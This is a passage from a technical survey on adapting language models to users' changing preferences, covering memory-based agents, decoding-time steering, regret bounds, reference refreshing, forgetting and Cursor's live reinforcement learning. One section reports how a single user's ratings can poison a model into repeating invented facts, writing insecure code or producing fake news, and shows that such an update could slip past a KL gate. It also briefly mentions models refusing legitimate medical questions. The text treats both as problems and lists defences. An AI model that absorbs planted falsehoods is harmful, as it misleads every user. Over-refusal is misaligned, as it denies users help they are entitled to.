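Most of the edits that CIPHER's summaries still needed came from failing to identify the user's preference, not from the frozen model. When its prompt included the true preference, GPT-4 wrote summaries that needed only 6,573 tokens of edits. In the version of CIPHER whose summaries needed the fewest edits, the inferred description was closer to the right preference than to any of the other four only 48% of the time, against 20% by chance. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit a small sample of drafts to fit the given preferences. On average, they left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference.

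Written notes have an advantage over changed weights because the user can read and correct them. If she doesn't, CIPHER will be slow to follow a change. It adds notes without removing any and, like EXACT, ignores their dates when retrieving them, so outdated notes would still outnumber new ones long after the user's switch at request 51. The experiments did not test this, since the preference for each type of source stayed the same throughout.

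### Asking before acting, correcting afterwards

Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF) can rewrite an outdated note. Liang, Kruk and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) for agents that act on a user's behalf, such as a household robot. In round $t$, the user has a hidden preference state $M^*_t$, which the agent estimates with a written memory $\hat M_t$. The agent makes an error when its action differs from the best one under $M^*_t$.

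In the paper's example, Kate asks for a drink. The agent's memory is empty, so it asks what she likes, stores "Coke" and brings her one. The next day she is sleepy. The agent brings Coke again, and she says she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but her taste has changed and she now wants coffee. The agent had no reason to ask, because its memory contained a clear answer.

PAHF uses feedback at two points. Before acting, the agent retrieves relevant notes, and if the request is still ambiguous, it asks the user a question and stores the answer. After acting, if the action was wrong, the user corrects the agent. A language model then checks whether the correction contains a preference worth storing and, if so, writes a short note. If an existing note is similar enough, the model merges the two and replaces the old note with the result. Otherwise, the system adds the new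 note.

Liang and colleagues bound the expected number of errors. Suppose that preferences switch at most $K$ times in $T$ rounds, that a fraction $\gamma$ of the rounds is ambiguous, and that in those rounds the agent asks up to $k$ questions with $m$ possible answers each. The dynamic regret then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = O\big(K + \gamma T m^{-k}\big).$$

If 20 of 100 rounds are ambiguous and the system asks one yes-or-no question in each of those 20, it makes at most 10 expected errors in them. With three questions in each, it makes at most 2.5. If there is one switch during the 100 rounds, it adds one more error. The bound does not count the user's effort in answering.

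The switching term does not grow with $T$, unlike the bounds for dueling bandits, because a correction states what the user wants whereas a choice between two answers is only noisy evidence. This advantage depends on three assumptions:

- The user's answers to questions are always truthful.
- Each question divides the remaining probability of a wrong action by at least $m$.
- One correction is enough for the agent to act correctly in every unambiguous round until the next switch.

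The last assumption is very strong. If Kate's tastes in drinks, storage and room temperature all change at once, the agent can't learn about the shelves from a correction about coffee, so it needs at least one correction for each. Immediate updates are also risky if feedback is unreliable, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF cannot handle mistaken corrections. The running user sometimes chooses against her own preference, and an agent that treated each such choice as a correction would keep reversing what it had stored.

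The paper also argues that corrections are necessary. In its construction, an agent that ignores them makes at least 25 errors on average in 100 rounds. However, every round counts as unambiguous in the proof, so the agent never asks anything, even though the switch could come at any time. An agent that allowed for a possible switch could occasionally check whether a note was still right, and detect some changes without any correction.

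### How PAHF coped with changed preferences

Each benchmark had four phases. Agents based on GPT-4o first practised with feedback from simulated users, then took a test on new tasks without feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the agents practised and took a test again. The household benchmark had 40 users with 30 tasks each per phase, and the change inverted the reasoning behind their preferences. For example, a user who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy, in order to rest, now wanted an energy drink. The shopping benchmark had 20 users with 45 tasks each, and the change reshuffled which product features they liked.

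| Feedback used | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

The numbers are success rates in percent. The clearest result is that the questions-only agent ended up below an agent with no memory in the household tasks. Once it had notes, it rarely asked questions, so it kept acting on preferences that no longer held. Agents that received corrections recovered fully. Adding questions to corrections made no real difference to the household score after the change (68.8 against 68.3, with standard errors above 1), though it reduced the errors made along the way.

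The shopping scores are harder to interpret. All three learning agents did much better after the preferences changed than before, even the one that only asked questions, so something other than adaptation must have raised their scores. The agents may have benefited from the extra practice, or the new preferences may have been easier to satisfy.

The agents also went through the same tasks several times, and the simulated user corrected every wrong action. In the shopping tasks, the correction named the exact feature that made the product unacceptable. The results show that a written memory can replace an old preference when corrections are repeated and precise, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a user changes her mind and doesn't complain.

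### Amulet: amplifying a stated preference

A system can also change the probabilities from which the model draws each token. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, do this by comparing two predictions for the next token $a$. One, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, uses only the question. The other, $\pi_1$, also uses a preference prompt, such as a request for a concise answer. Amulet then revises $\pi_1$ over many passes, scoring each token by how much more likely it is than in the base prediction:

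$$u_n(a) = \alpha\big(\log \pi_n(a) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\big).$$

Here $n$ counts passes over a single token, not rounds with the user. The revision follows an online-learning method called follow-the-regularised-leader, which favours options with a high total score so far but penalises large moves. One penalty, of strength $\lambda$, applies to departures from $\pi_1$, and another, of strength $1/\eta$, to departures from the previous pass. The best next step has an exact formula, which makes the many passes cheap:

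$$\pi_{n+1}(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(a) + \lambda\eta n \log \pi_1(a) + \log \pi_n(a)}{\lambda\eta n + 1}\right).$$

After the last pass, the system draws the token and starts afresh on the next one.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Substituting the scores into it, pass by pass, gives

$$\pi_n(a) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\left(\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}\right)^{c_n}, \qquad c_1 = 1, \quad c_{n+1} = \frac{\alpha\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i + \lambda\eta n + c_n}{\lambda\eta n + 1}.$$

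Amulet therefore multiplies the preference prompt's effect on the log-probabilities by a factor $c_n$, which is the same for every token. Most runs did best with 40 to 80 passes. With the paper's settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 10$), the factor is about 5.2 after 40 passes and 5.9 after 80. Suppose the model can only stop or continue at some point, and the request for brevity on its own raises the chance of stopping from 10% to 20%. With 60 passes, Amulet raises that chance to about 91%.

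At these settings the factor also grows without limit, roughly with the logarithm of the number of passes. This growth conflicts with the paper's claim that the process converges quickly. It fits the finding that too many passes lower the scores, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to over-fitting an approximate measure of the user's preference.

Amulet was tested on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four sets of questions, and preferences for creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. It received the highest score from a reward model in 75% of the 64 combinations of model, question set and preference. Linear Alignment, an earlier method that shifts the probabilities in one step, came first in 20%. For concise answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.38 without the preference, 0.42 with the preference in the prompt, 0.51 with Linear Alignment and 0.57 with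 Amulet. Amulet scored highest in every combination with Llama-3.1-8B but in only 56% with Qwen2-7B. For verbose answers from Qwen2-7B, its average was slightly below that of the unmodified model.

Amulet relies on the user to state what she wants in the preference prompt and does not learn a changed preference from feedback. Its learning within each token does not carry over to the next token or the next round. If she changes the prompt at request 51, the next answer can already be short, whereas none of the methods that learn from her reactions could adapt that quickly. But if the prompt still asks for detail, Amulet will amplify the outdated preference. Amulet could be useful alongside a memory such as PAHF's, which would supply the preference prompt.

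### T-POP: learning a reward for a frozen model

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, learn the preference from the user's choices and use it to guide a frozen model. In each round the system writes two answers and the user picks one. A small neural network $r$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, estimates how well a piece of text suits her. While writing an answer, the system gives each candidate token $v$ the score

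$$\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid y) + \omega\, r([y,v];\theta),$$

where $y$ is the text so far and $\omega$ sets the strength of personalisation. The first answer always takes the token with the highest score. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty,

$$\omega\nu\,\big\|\nabla r([y_2,v];\theta) - \nabla r([y_1,v_1];\theta)\big\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

In this expression, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers so far, $v_1$ is the token just chosen for the first one, and $\nu$ sets the amount of exploration. The gradient $\nabla r$ measures how the network's estimate changes with its parameters. The matrix $V$ accumulates the differences between the gradients of earlier pairs, so the bonus is large when the two answers differ in a way the system hasn't yet explored. The method is a neural version of the dueling bandit.

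After each choice, the system uses the Bradley-Terry loss to retrain the reward network on all the comparisons so far. Retraining can run in the background while the user continues with the previous version of the network.

T-POP needs no description of the user's preference, but it gives every past comparison the same weight, so it would follow the running user's change as slowly as DPO does when trained on her whole history. The uncertainty bonus makes this worse. Because $V$ only grows, the bonus for short answers shrinks as the system gathers comparisons about length, and nothing restores it when those comparisons become outdated. A developer could discount old comparisons in the loss, as NS-DPO does, but would also have to discount them in $V$. The system can also stop showing pairs at any point and freeze the reward network, after which it would not adapt to later changes at all.

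Qu and colleagues support the method with two regret bounds from earlier work. The first, for neural dueling bandits, is of order $\sqrt{T}$ multiplied by a measure of the network's complexity. The second, for linear bandits that choose one token at a time, is of order $L\sqrt{T}$ for answers of up to $L$ tokens, and needs an extra assumption about how the value of texts changes as they share more words. Neither bound covers T-POP's exact combination of a neural reward and token-by-token choices, and both compare the system with a single unchanging reward.

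The experiments used GPT-4o to simulate users with the same four kinds of preference as in Amulet's experiments. Qu and colleagues report that T-POP clearly outperformed the other personalisation methods they tested and kept improving with more feedback. In each round of feedback, the user has to read two answers, one of which the system writes partly to learn from her reaction.

*UPSHIFT* avoids this extra reading by learning from ordinary requests for revision. For each past conversation, it records the model's internal activations during the first answer and during an answer written after feedback, and takes the difference. It averages these differences over a user's conversations to get a steering vector, which it adds to the activations when the model answers a new question. In tests with Qwen3-8B and 40 simulated users, the best version raised the average Elo rating from 1,364 to 1,605.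 By the Elo formula, that gap corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. Vectors taken from other users did less well, so part of the gain was specific to the person. However, the average weights all conversations equally, so if a user asked for more detail in the first half of them and less in the second half, the two directions could cancel out.

### Choosing between text and weights

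The methods so far compete with retraining, but few studies compare the two on the same terms. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who prepares configurations in advance, each combining a prompt with a set of weights. In every round, a selector picks a configuration and learns from the result. A text-only selector can change the prompt but keeps the original weights, a parameter-only selector can change the weights but keeps the original prompt, and a joint selector can use any combination.

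Earlier choices can affect later results. A coding agent, for instance, inherits the files that a previous configuration changed. Kim and colleagues therefore use a form of policy regret and compare the selector with the best joint configuration as if that one had been in use from the start. Let $d_t(a)$ be the loss that configuration $a$ would have had in round $t$ if the system had always used it, and $D(a)$ the sum over all rounds. Let $L^{\text{dep}}$ be the loss that the deployed system actually had, and $L^{\text{diag}}$ the sum of $d_t(A_t)$ for the configurations $A_t$ that it chose. The excess loss then has three parts:

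$$L^{\text{dep}} - \min_{\text{joint}} D = \underbrace{L^{\text{diag}} - \min_{\text{family}} D}_{\text{selection regret}} + \underbrace{\min_{\text{family}} D - \min_{\text{joint}} D}_{\text{family restriction}} + \underbrace{L^{\text{dep}} - L^{\text{diag}}}_{\text{state effect}}.$$

Selection regret measures how well the selector chose among its own options. Family restriction is the loss from not having better options. The state effect is the harm or benefit from the mixed history that the system's actual choices produced. It can be negative because inheriting another configuration's work sometimes helps.

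The paper proves that selection regret and the state effect together grow more slowly than $T$, under these conditions:

- The rule that turns a history of choices into a loss is fixed before the selector makes its random draws.
- A choice stops affecting the loss after at most $m$ rounds.
- After each round, the selector learns what every configuration would have lost if the system had used it throughout.
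- The selector switches rarely. It keeps its current configuration with a probability that falls as that configuration's loss rises, and otherwise draws a new one in favour of those with the lowest total loss.

For $N$ configurations that start with equal weight, the bound is

$$2\sqrt{\log N\,\big[T/8 + m(T-1)\big]}.$$

With two configurations and 100 rounds, it is about 6 if earlier choices have no effect and about 34 if their effect lasts four rounds.

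A real deployment would rarely meet these conditions, since it reveals only the result of the configuration in use. The system can then hold each configuration for a block of rounds, as in the earlier work on policy regret. This gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$ if influence is still limited. Kim and colleagues show that without such a limit, for any selector there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least $(T-1)/2$.

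None of these guarantees covers the loss from family restriction. If the best available prompt fails on 5 more requests in every 100 than the best joint configuration, the system will have about that many extra failures, however well it learns to choose among its prompts.

### Low regret with more failures

Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries, gives a clear example. Kim and colleagues combined six prompts with four sets of weights, namely the original Qwen3.5-9B and three versions with trained adapters. They trained the adapters three times and averaged the results over 1,034 questions. The questions are independent of one another, so there is no state effect:

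| | Text only | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Number of configurations | 6 | 24 |
| Failures of the best fixed configuration | 351.0 | 299.7 |
| Selection regret | 8.9 | 15.4 |
| Family restriction | 51.3 | 0 |
| Expected failures of the selector | 359.9 | 315.0 |

The text-only selector had lower regret but about 45 more failures. Its regret was low mainly because the six prompts were almost interchangeable, with accuracies between 63.7% and 66.1%. Picking one at random for each question would have led to 361.3 failures, so learning prevented fewer than two failures. The joint selector had more configurations to choose from and made worse mistakes while learning, but its best options were much better.

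This does not establish that changing weights is better than changing text. The adapters were trained on thousands of similar questions, while the prompts were six fixed instructions, two of which included worked examples. The joint selector also did not clearly beat the parameter-only one, which had 319.4 failures. When Kim and colleagues gave every selector four configurations, the parameter-only and joint selectors did about equally well, and the text-only selector still did much worse.

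Switching configurations more often had little effect on failures in a related test on SParC, where users ask a series of connected questions and the model's earlier queries stay in its context. A selector that drew a new configuration every round switched about 1,145 times in 1,203 rounds and had 489.8 failures. One designed to switch rarely switched about 12 times and had 492.2 failures. The difference of 2.4 failures is about one and a half times its simulation error, so it is weak evidence that frequent switching helped.

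Spider does not include users whose preferences change, and every comparison is with one fixed configuration, which shares the weakness of static regret when they do. Dynamic regret, which compares against the best option in each round, would correct this weakness but not the problem of limited options. Suppose an assistant chooses among three prompts that all produce long answers, and the user wants shorter ones from request 51 on. Every answer from then on is too long, yet the assistant has no regret relative to those prompts, even under the dynamic measure. Adding a prompt for short answers would let the assistant meet the user's preference, although it could then incur regret by choosing one of the other prompts.

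## How far should repeated updates move a model from its starting point?

A selector that chooses among prepared prompts can do no worse than its worst prompt, but a system that keeps retraining its weights has no such limit. After many updates, it may behave quite differently from the model its developer tested. The KL penalty limits this change by keeping the model close to a reference model, but it also makes the model slower to drop preferences that users no longer hold. The strength of this effect depends on whether the reference model stays fixed or is updated too.

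### A fixed and a refreshed reference

Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the user now wants short answers, which the reference model gives with probability 0.01, and the reward for a short answer is 1 point higher than for a detailed one. With $\beta = 0.5$, an update multiplies the odds of a short answer by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, raising its probability to about 0.07. More feedback will not raise it further, because this is already the best policy for the correct reward.

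If the developer instead makes each new policy the reference for the next update, the odds grow by the same factor every time:

| Updates | Fixed reference | Refreshed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

Refreshing $n$ times gives the same policy as a single update with a penalty $n$ times weaker. The model can therefore move far from its starting point even when each step is small. None of the first three steps has a KL divergence above 0.43, yet the third policy's divergence from the original model is 3.2.

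The shift toward short answers is what the user needs if she really prefers them. But if the 1-point advantage comes from an error in the reward model, a fixed reference limits the error to 7% of answers, while a refreshed one spreads it to 80% after three updates.

### What the regret analysis of EvoDPO shows

Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, propose EvoDPO, a version of DPO that refreshes its reference between training phases. They analyse an idealised version, a dueling bandit with Bradley-Terry choices and a finite set of answers. The reward is linear in known features, and its parameters move a total distance of at most $V$. If $J_t(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ in round $t$, the dynamic regret in that round is

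$$\underbrace{J_t(\pi^*_t) - J_t(\pi^{\mathrm{KL}}_t)}_{\text{reference bias}} + \underbrace{J_t(\pi^{\mathrm{KL}}_t) - J_t(\pi_t)}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

Here $\pi^*_t$ is the best policy, $\pi^{\mathrm{KL}}_t$ is the best policy under the KL penalty when the true reward is known, and $\pi_t$ is the learned policy.

A fixed reference can make the first term grow in proportion to time. Jeon and colleagues state this without a separate proof, but the example confirms it. A model that gives short answers 7% of the time loses 0.93 points per round, or 93 over 100 rounds, however well it has learned the reward. With a refresh after every round, the losses are 0.93, 0.64, 0.20, 0.03 and so on, for a total of about 1.8.

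For the refreshed reference, the theorem bounds the reference bias by a constant plus a multiple of $V$. With a sliding window of $W$ comparisons, the learner's total regret, up to constants and logarithms, is at most

$$WV + \frac{T}{\sqrt{W}} + V.$$

The best window is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Saha and Gupta's bound for gradual drift in dueling bandits depends on $V$ and $T$ in the same way.

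However, the proof assumes that the probability of every answer under the penalised policy stays above a fixed minimum, and repeated refreshing undermines this assumption. Each refresh multiplies in another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so the policy comes to depend on the sum of all past rewards, with the oldest counting as much as the newest. For the user who switches to short answers at request 51, a model that starts with even odds and refreshes after every request has odds of $e^{100}$ in favour of detail after 50 rounds. Each later update divides these odds by only $e^2$, so they are not even again until round 100. Pooling all her comparisons causes the same delay.

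One remedy is to keep a small probability on every kind of answer, as Saha and Gupta's algorithm does. If the developer mixes enough of the original model into each new reference to keep the probability of short answers at 1% or more, the model recovers within about three updates, as in the table.

Another assumption is that the best answer always beats every other answer by a fixed margin. This rules out a gradual change in which answer is best, because the old and new best answers would have to tie at some point.

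Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives no guarantee for fine-tuning a language model on whole texts, and that it leaves out three parts of their implementation: the choice among a limited set of checkpoints, the approximate measure of KL divergence, and the gate that accepts or rejects a new reference.

### A gate for new references

After each training phase, EvoDPO compares several versions of the model on a random sample of recent prompts. It nominates the one with the highest task score after a deduction for KL divergence from the current reference. The nominee becomes the new reference only if

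1. its score beats that of the current reference by a small set amount, and
2. its average KL divergence per token from the current reference is no more than 0.002.

Otherwise the old reference stays, and training continues from the latest policy.

The gate accepted 67.5% of nominees on a bandit problem with drifting rewards and 37.0% on a physics simulation, but only 7.7% on packing items into bins and 4.0% on planning routes. On the last two tasks, the system was close to having a fixed reference.

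The experiments are weak evidence about users, since programs scored the solutions and no person expressed a preference. Refreshing the reference without the gate gave the same score as keeping it fixed on the drifting bandit, −0.5023, but reduced the error on the physics task from 0.0018 to 0.0004. The full system, which made further gains, added the gate and several helper models together, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

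The bandit test was also far from the slow drift that the theorem requires. Its movement budget was 8,000 over 2,000 steps. The reward parameters form a vector of length 1, which can move at most 4,000 in that time, so the budget imposed no limit.

Even a strict gate limits only how far each update moves the model. A developer who wants to limit the total distance also has to compare each candidate model with the original.

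### Measuring what a model forgets

Moving away from the original model matters mainly if the model loses useful behaviour. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures catastrophic forgetting as the fall in average benchmark scores relative to the reference model. This measure can hide cumulative losses if the reference is refreshed at each update. If a model loses one point in each of ten updates, each measurement shows a loss of only one point, but the total loss is ten points.

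In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by refreshing the reference for training but always evaluating against the original model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another. Their accuracy measure is the share of held-out pairs in which the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no net change.

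| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Accuracy on the first objective, before and after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmlessness | helpfulness | 67.0 → 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness | harmlessness | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity | coherence | 86.1 → 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence | verbosity | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness | helpfulness | 95.6 → 95.9 |

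The order of training made a large difference. On HH-RLHF, the average margin by which the model had learned to favour the better answer shrank by 23.6% when harmlessness came first and by 68.8% when helpfulness did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safety signal is much stronger, later training did not weaken harmlessness. The updates for the second objective were nearly at right angles to those for the first, so the losses probably didn't come from direct opposition between the two. Bhandari and colleagues suspect more indirect drift in the weights, though they measured only the small adapters they trained. SDPO's three compatible preferences, like harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, survived later training.

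### Training that protects earlier preferences

Most methods for preserving old behaviour add something to the training loss. Chen and colleagues summarise them in one general objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}^{(t)} + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(\pi, \pi_{<t}) - \gamma\, \mathcal{M}_{<t}.$$

The first term fits current preferences, the second penalises departures from earlier policies, and the optional third rewards consistency with a memory of past preferences. A large $\lambda$ preserves earlier behaviour but limits adaptation.

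*COPR* (2024) replaces a fixed $\lambda$ with explicit limits. For each new task, the target is the best policy with the previous model as the reference. The method also stores 5% of the data from each earlier task, along with that task's target policy. During training on the new task, the model is meant to stay no further from each old target than it was at the start. If it exceeds one of these limits, the penalty for that old task increases until the model moves back.

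The test sequence had three tasks: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. If $a_{k,i}$ is the score on task $i$ after training on task $k$, the usual measure of forgetting over $N$ tasks is

$$F = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\max_{i \le k < N}\big(a_{k,i} - a_{N,i}\big),$$

the average fall from the best earlier score to the final one. With Llama-7B and scores between 0 and 1, COPR finished with an average of 0.774 and forgetting of 0.029. DPO with the same share of replayed data scored 0.758 and 0.024. COPR therefore ended up better overall, but it didn't forget less. Its limits on old tasks still mattered, because without them the average fell to 0.700 and forgetting rose to 0.054. Retraining on all the data each time gave an average of about 0.786, so COPR came close to that at a much lower cost.

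*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer sequence of six tasks covering instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The method reduces the DPO correction for pairs that the model already ranks correctly and replays some old data. After each task, it halves the part of the weight change that lies along the directions of earlier updates, then adds the edited change to the model.

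Li and colleagues report backward transfer, the average change in the score on each earlier task between learning it and the end of the sequence. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LifeAlign reached +0.91 points, compared with −4.46 for plain replay and −13.36 for training on the tasks in turn without protection against forgetting. Its final average was 37.7, close to the 38.0 from training on all six tasks together. One competitor had better backward transfer, at +1.85, but it had learned so little that it had little to forget, and its final score was only 18.8. The comparison did not include COPR.

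These tests reward a model for keeping everything it has learned, which is the wrong goal once a user changes her mind. When she switches from detailed to short answers, the model should do worse on her old preference. LifeAlign would hinder this change because its replayed data would include outdated pairs, and DPO makes its largest corrections on those. It would also halve an update that reverses an earlier one, because the two lie along the same direction. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish forgetting, where good behaviour decays, from conflict, where two norms are incompatible. They find that most current methods deal only with forgetting.

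### Users who feed the model falsehoods

A model that adapts to its users can also be corrupted by them. In 2025, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user who can only write prompts and rate answers may alter what a model later tells everyone else. After preference training on the ratings, their models were more likely to repeat invented facts, write insecure code and produce fake financial news.

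Refreshing the reference makes such damage harder to undo, because later KL penalties then apply to any move away from the planted content. The damage could easily pass a gate like EvoDPO's. If an update changes the answers to one prompt in 10,000, with a KL divergence of 5 on that prompt, the average divergence rises by only 0.0005, a quarter of the permitted amount.

Possible defences include capping how much any one account can influence training, requiring unrelated users to agree, automatically screening out suspicious feedback, and testing each new version before release. Each has drawbacks. Requiring agreement can exclude feedback from people with unusual but legitimate tastes, and screening can reject a real change of preference, as the filter in RLHI might. Pre-release tests catch only the falsehoods that testers thought to look for. Keeping a user's feedback out of the shared weights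 protects everyone else most reliably, although that user's own copy or memory can still go wrong.

### What should follow users, and what should stay fixed

Chen and colleagues suggest keeping safety constraints in frozen layers and updating preferences about helpfulness in small adapters. One argument for this is that a thumbs-up is evidence of what a user likes but only weak evidence of whether a claim is true or an answer is safe for others. Another is that safety can erode without any hostile feedback. On HH-RLHF, for example, the model became less harmless when it was later trained on helpfulness.

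The case against freezing is that the starting point has no special authority, since it reflects the preferences of a few people, such as InstructGPT's contractors. Freezing a model also preserves its developer's mistakes, such as refusing legitimate medical questions, and Chen and colleagues themselves point out that regulations and cultural norms change. The boundary between what to freeze and what to update is also hard to draw. A user who asks for two sentences about combining two medicines is expressing a preference about length, but the shorter answer may leave out a safety warning.

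Freezing some of the layers wouldn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays close to its starting point, because an adapter can change a network's output even when the other weights stay the same. The developer has to test the behaviour directly.

Length, tone, format and level of detail should adapt quickly to each user, with a reference model that changes over time but always retains some of the original. Factual claims and safety limits should not change in response to ratings alone. Developers should revise them using evidence they have checked, and test the result against both the original model and the previous version. If a user wants a two-sentence answer, the assistant should shorten the explanation but keep any safety warning.

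## What happened when products trained on live user feedback?

Nearly all the tests described so far used simulated users or stored conversations. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in language models, has retrained two of its models several times a day on its customers' reactions. OpenAI used customers' ratings in one of its occasional updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update in April 2025, within days of releasing it. Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies themselves.

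### Cursor Tab: learning when to show nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the system also has to learn when not to make one. One solution is a separate filter, like the one GitHub Copilot used in 2022 to hide any suggestion that scored below 15% on a formula with 11 inputs. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself.

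They explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

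To raise the average reward $J$, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, a situation $s$ in the editor and an action $a$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

In practice, the system samples suggestions, observes the user's response, and makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

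Cursor needs on-policy data because this formula averages over the current policy's actions. Suppose the model shows a suggestion half the time and users accept it 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.05, so training makes it rarer. If the updated model shows it 10% of the time, the old data contain five times as many examples of it as the new model would produce. Reusing those data without a correction would make the suggestion's contribution to the next update five times too large. Developers can reweight old data, but the estimates become noisier as the old and new policies diverge. Cursor instead releases the new model and collects fresh reactions. In September 2025, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

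The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 253 of 790, and rejections would fall from 750 to 537. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain do not give the actual acceptance rate or the size of the comparison.

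Tab's reward also makes some changes in preference easier to detect than others. If programmers tire of a kind of suggestion, they reject it more often and the model learns to withhold it. But the model has almost nothing to learn from when they start to want something it has stopped offering, because showing nothing earns a reward of 0 whatever they wanted. The random replays in ANACONDA address the same problem.

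### One Composer cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands at a user's request. Cursor does most of its training in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a simulation can reproduce the user's computer well but not the user, who directs the work and judges it. They therefore continue training on real sessions, in a cycle of about five hours:

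1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and records how users respond to it.
2. The system turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests that look for significant losses in quality.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the next cycle begins.

The tests in step 4 include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code. Cursor also tests how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. These tests could detect a checkpoint that has become worse at programming, but they are less likely to show whether it still suits customers who work differently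 from Cursor's engineers.

The short cycle keeps the data almost fully on-policy, but the reward is still noisy and each update needs a large batch. One reason is that a user makes each request only once. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure to Cursor, explains that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times, so the trainer can compare the attempts. With a single live attempt, the trainer can't easily tell a bad answer from a difficult task. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that live training leaves processors idle while the system waits for data. Live training also can't build a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model or give feedback on it.

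Cassano describes the live signal as whether the user was "happy or sad" about an answer, but Cursor has not published the full reward. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz (2026) describe two measures that Cursor uses to test changes to the software around the model. The first is the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's files after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether she was satisfied. Pasting in an error report counts against the agent, and moving on to the next feature counts strongly in its favour. SDPO, by contrast, mostly learns nothing from an unrelated next message. By Cursor's second measure, the user in the running example, who skims a long answer and asks her next question, would probably count as satisfied.

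### How much did Composer improve?

Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5, introduced in February 2026, with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues report three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

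All three are improvements, but the company reported them itself, and the post gives no sample sizes, confidence intervals, test dates or starting rates. The post also doesn't specify whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points, or how long an edit had to survive to count.

These details affect how large the improvement is. If users had been dissatisfied in 10% of conversations and the change is relative, the rate would fall to about 9.7%, or one fewer dissatisfied follow-up in roughly 320 conversations. An experiment would need about 140,000 independent conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Cursor may well have that many, so the missing numbers are not a reason to think the result is noise, but without them an outside reader can't check it.

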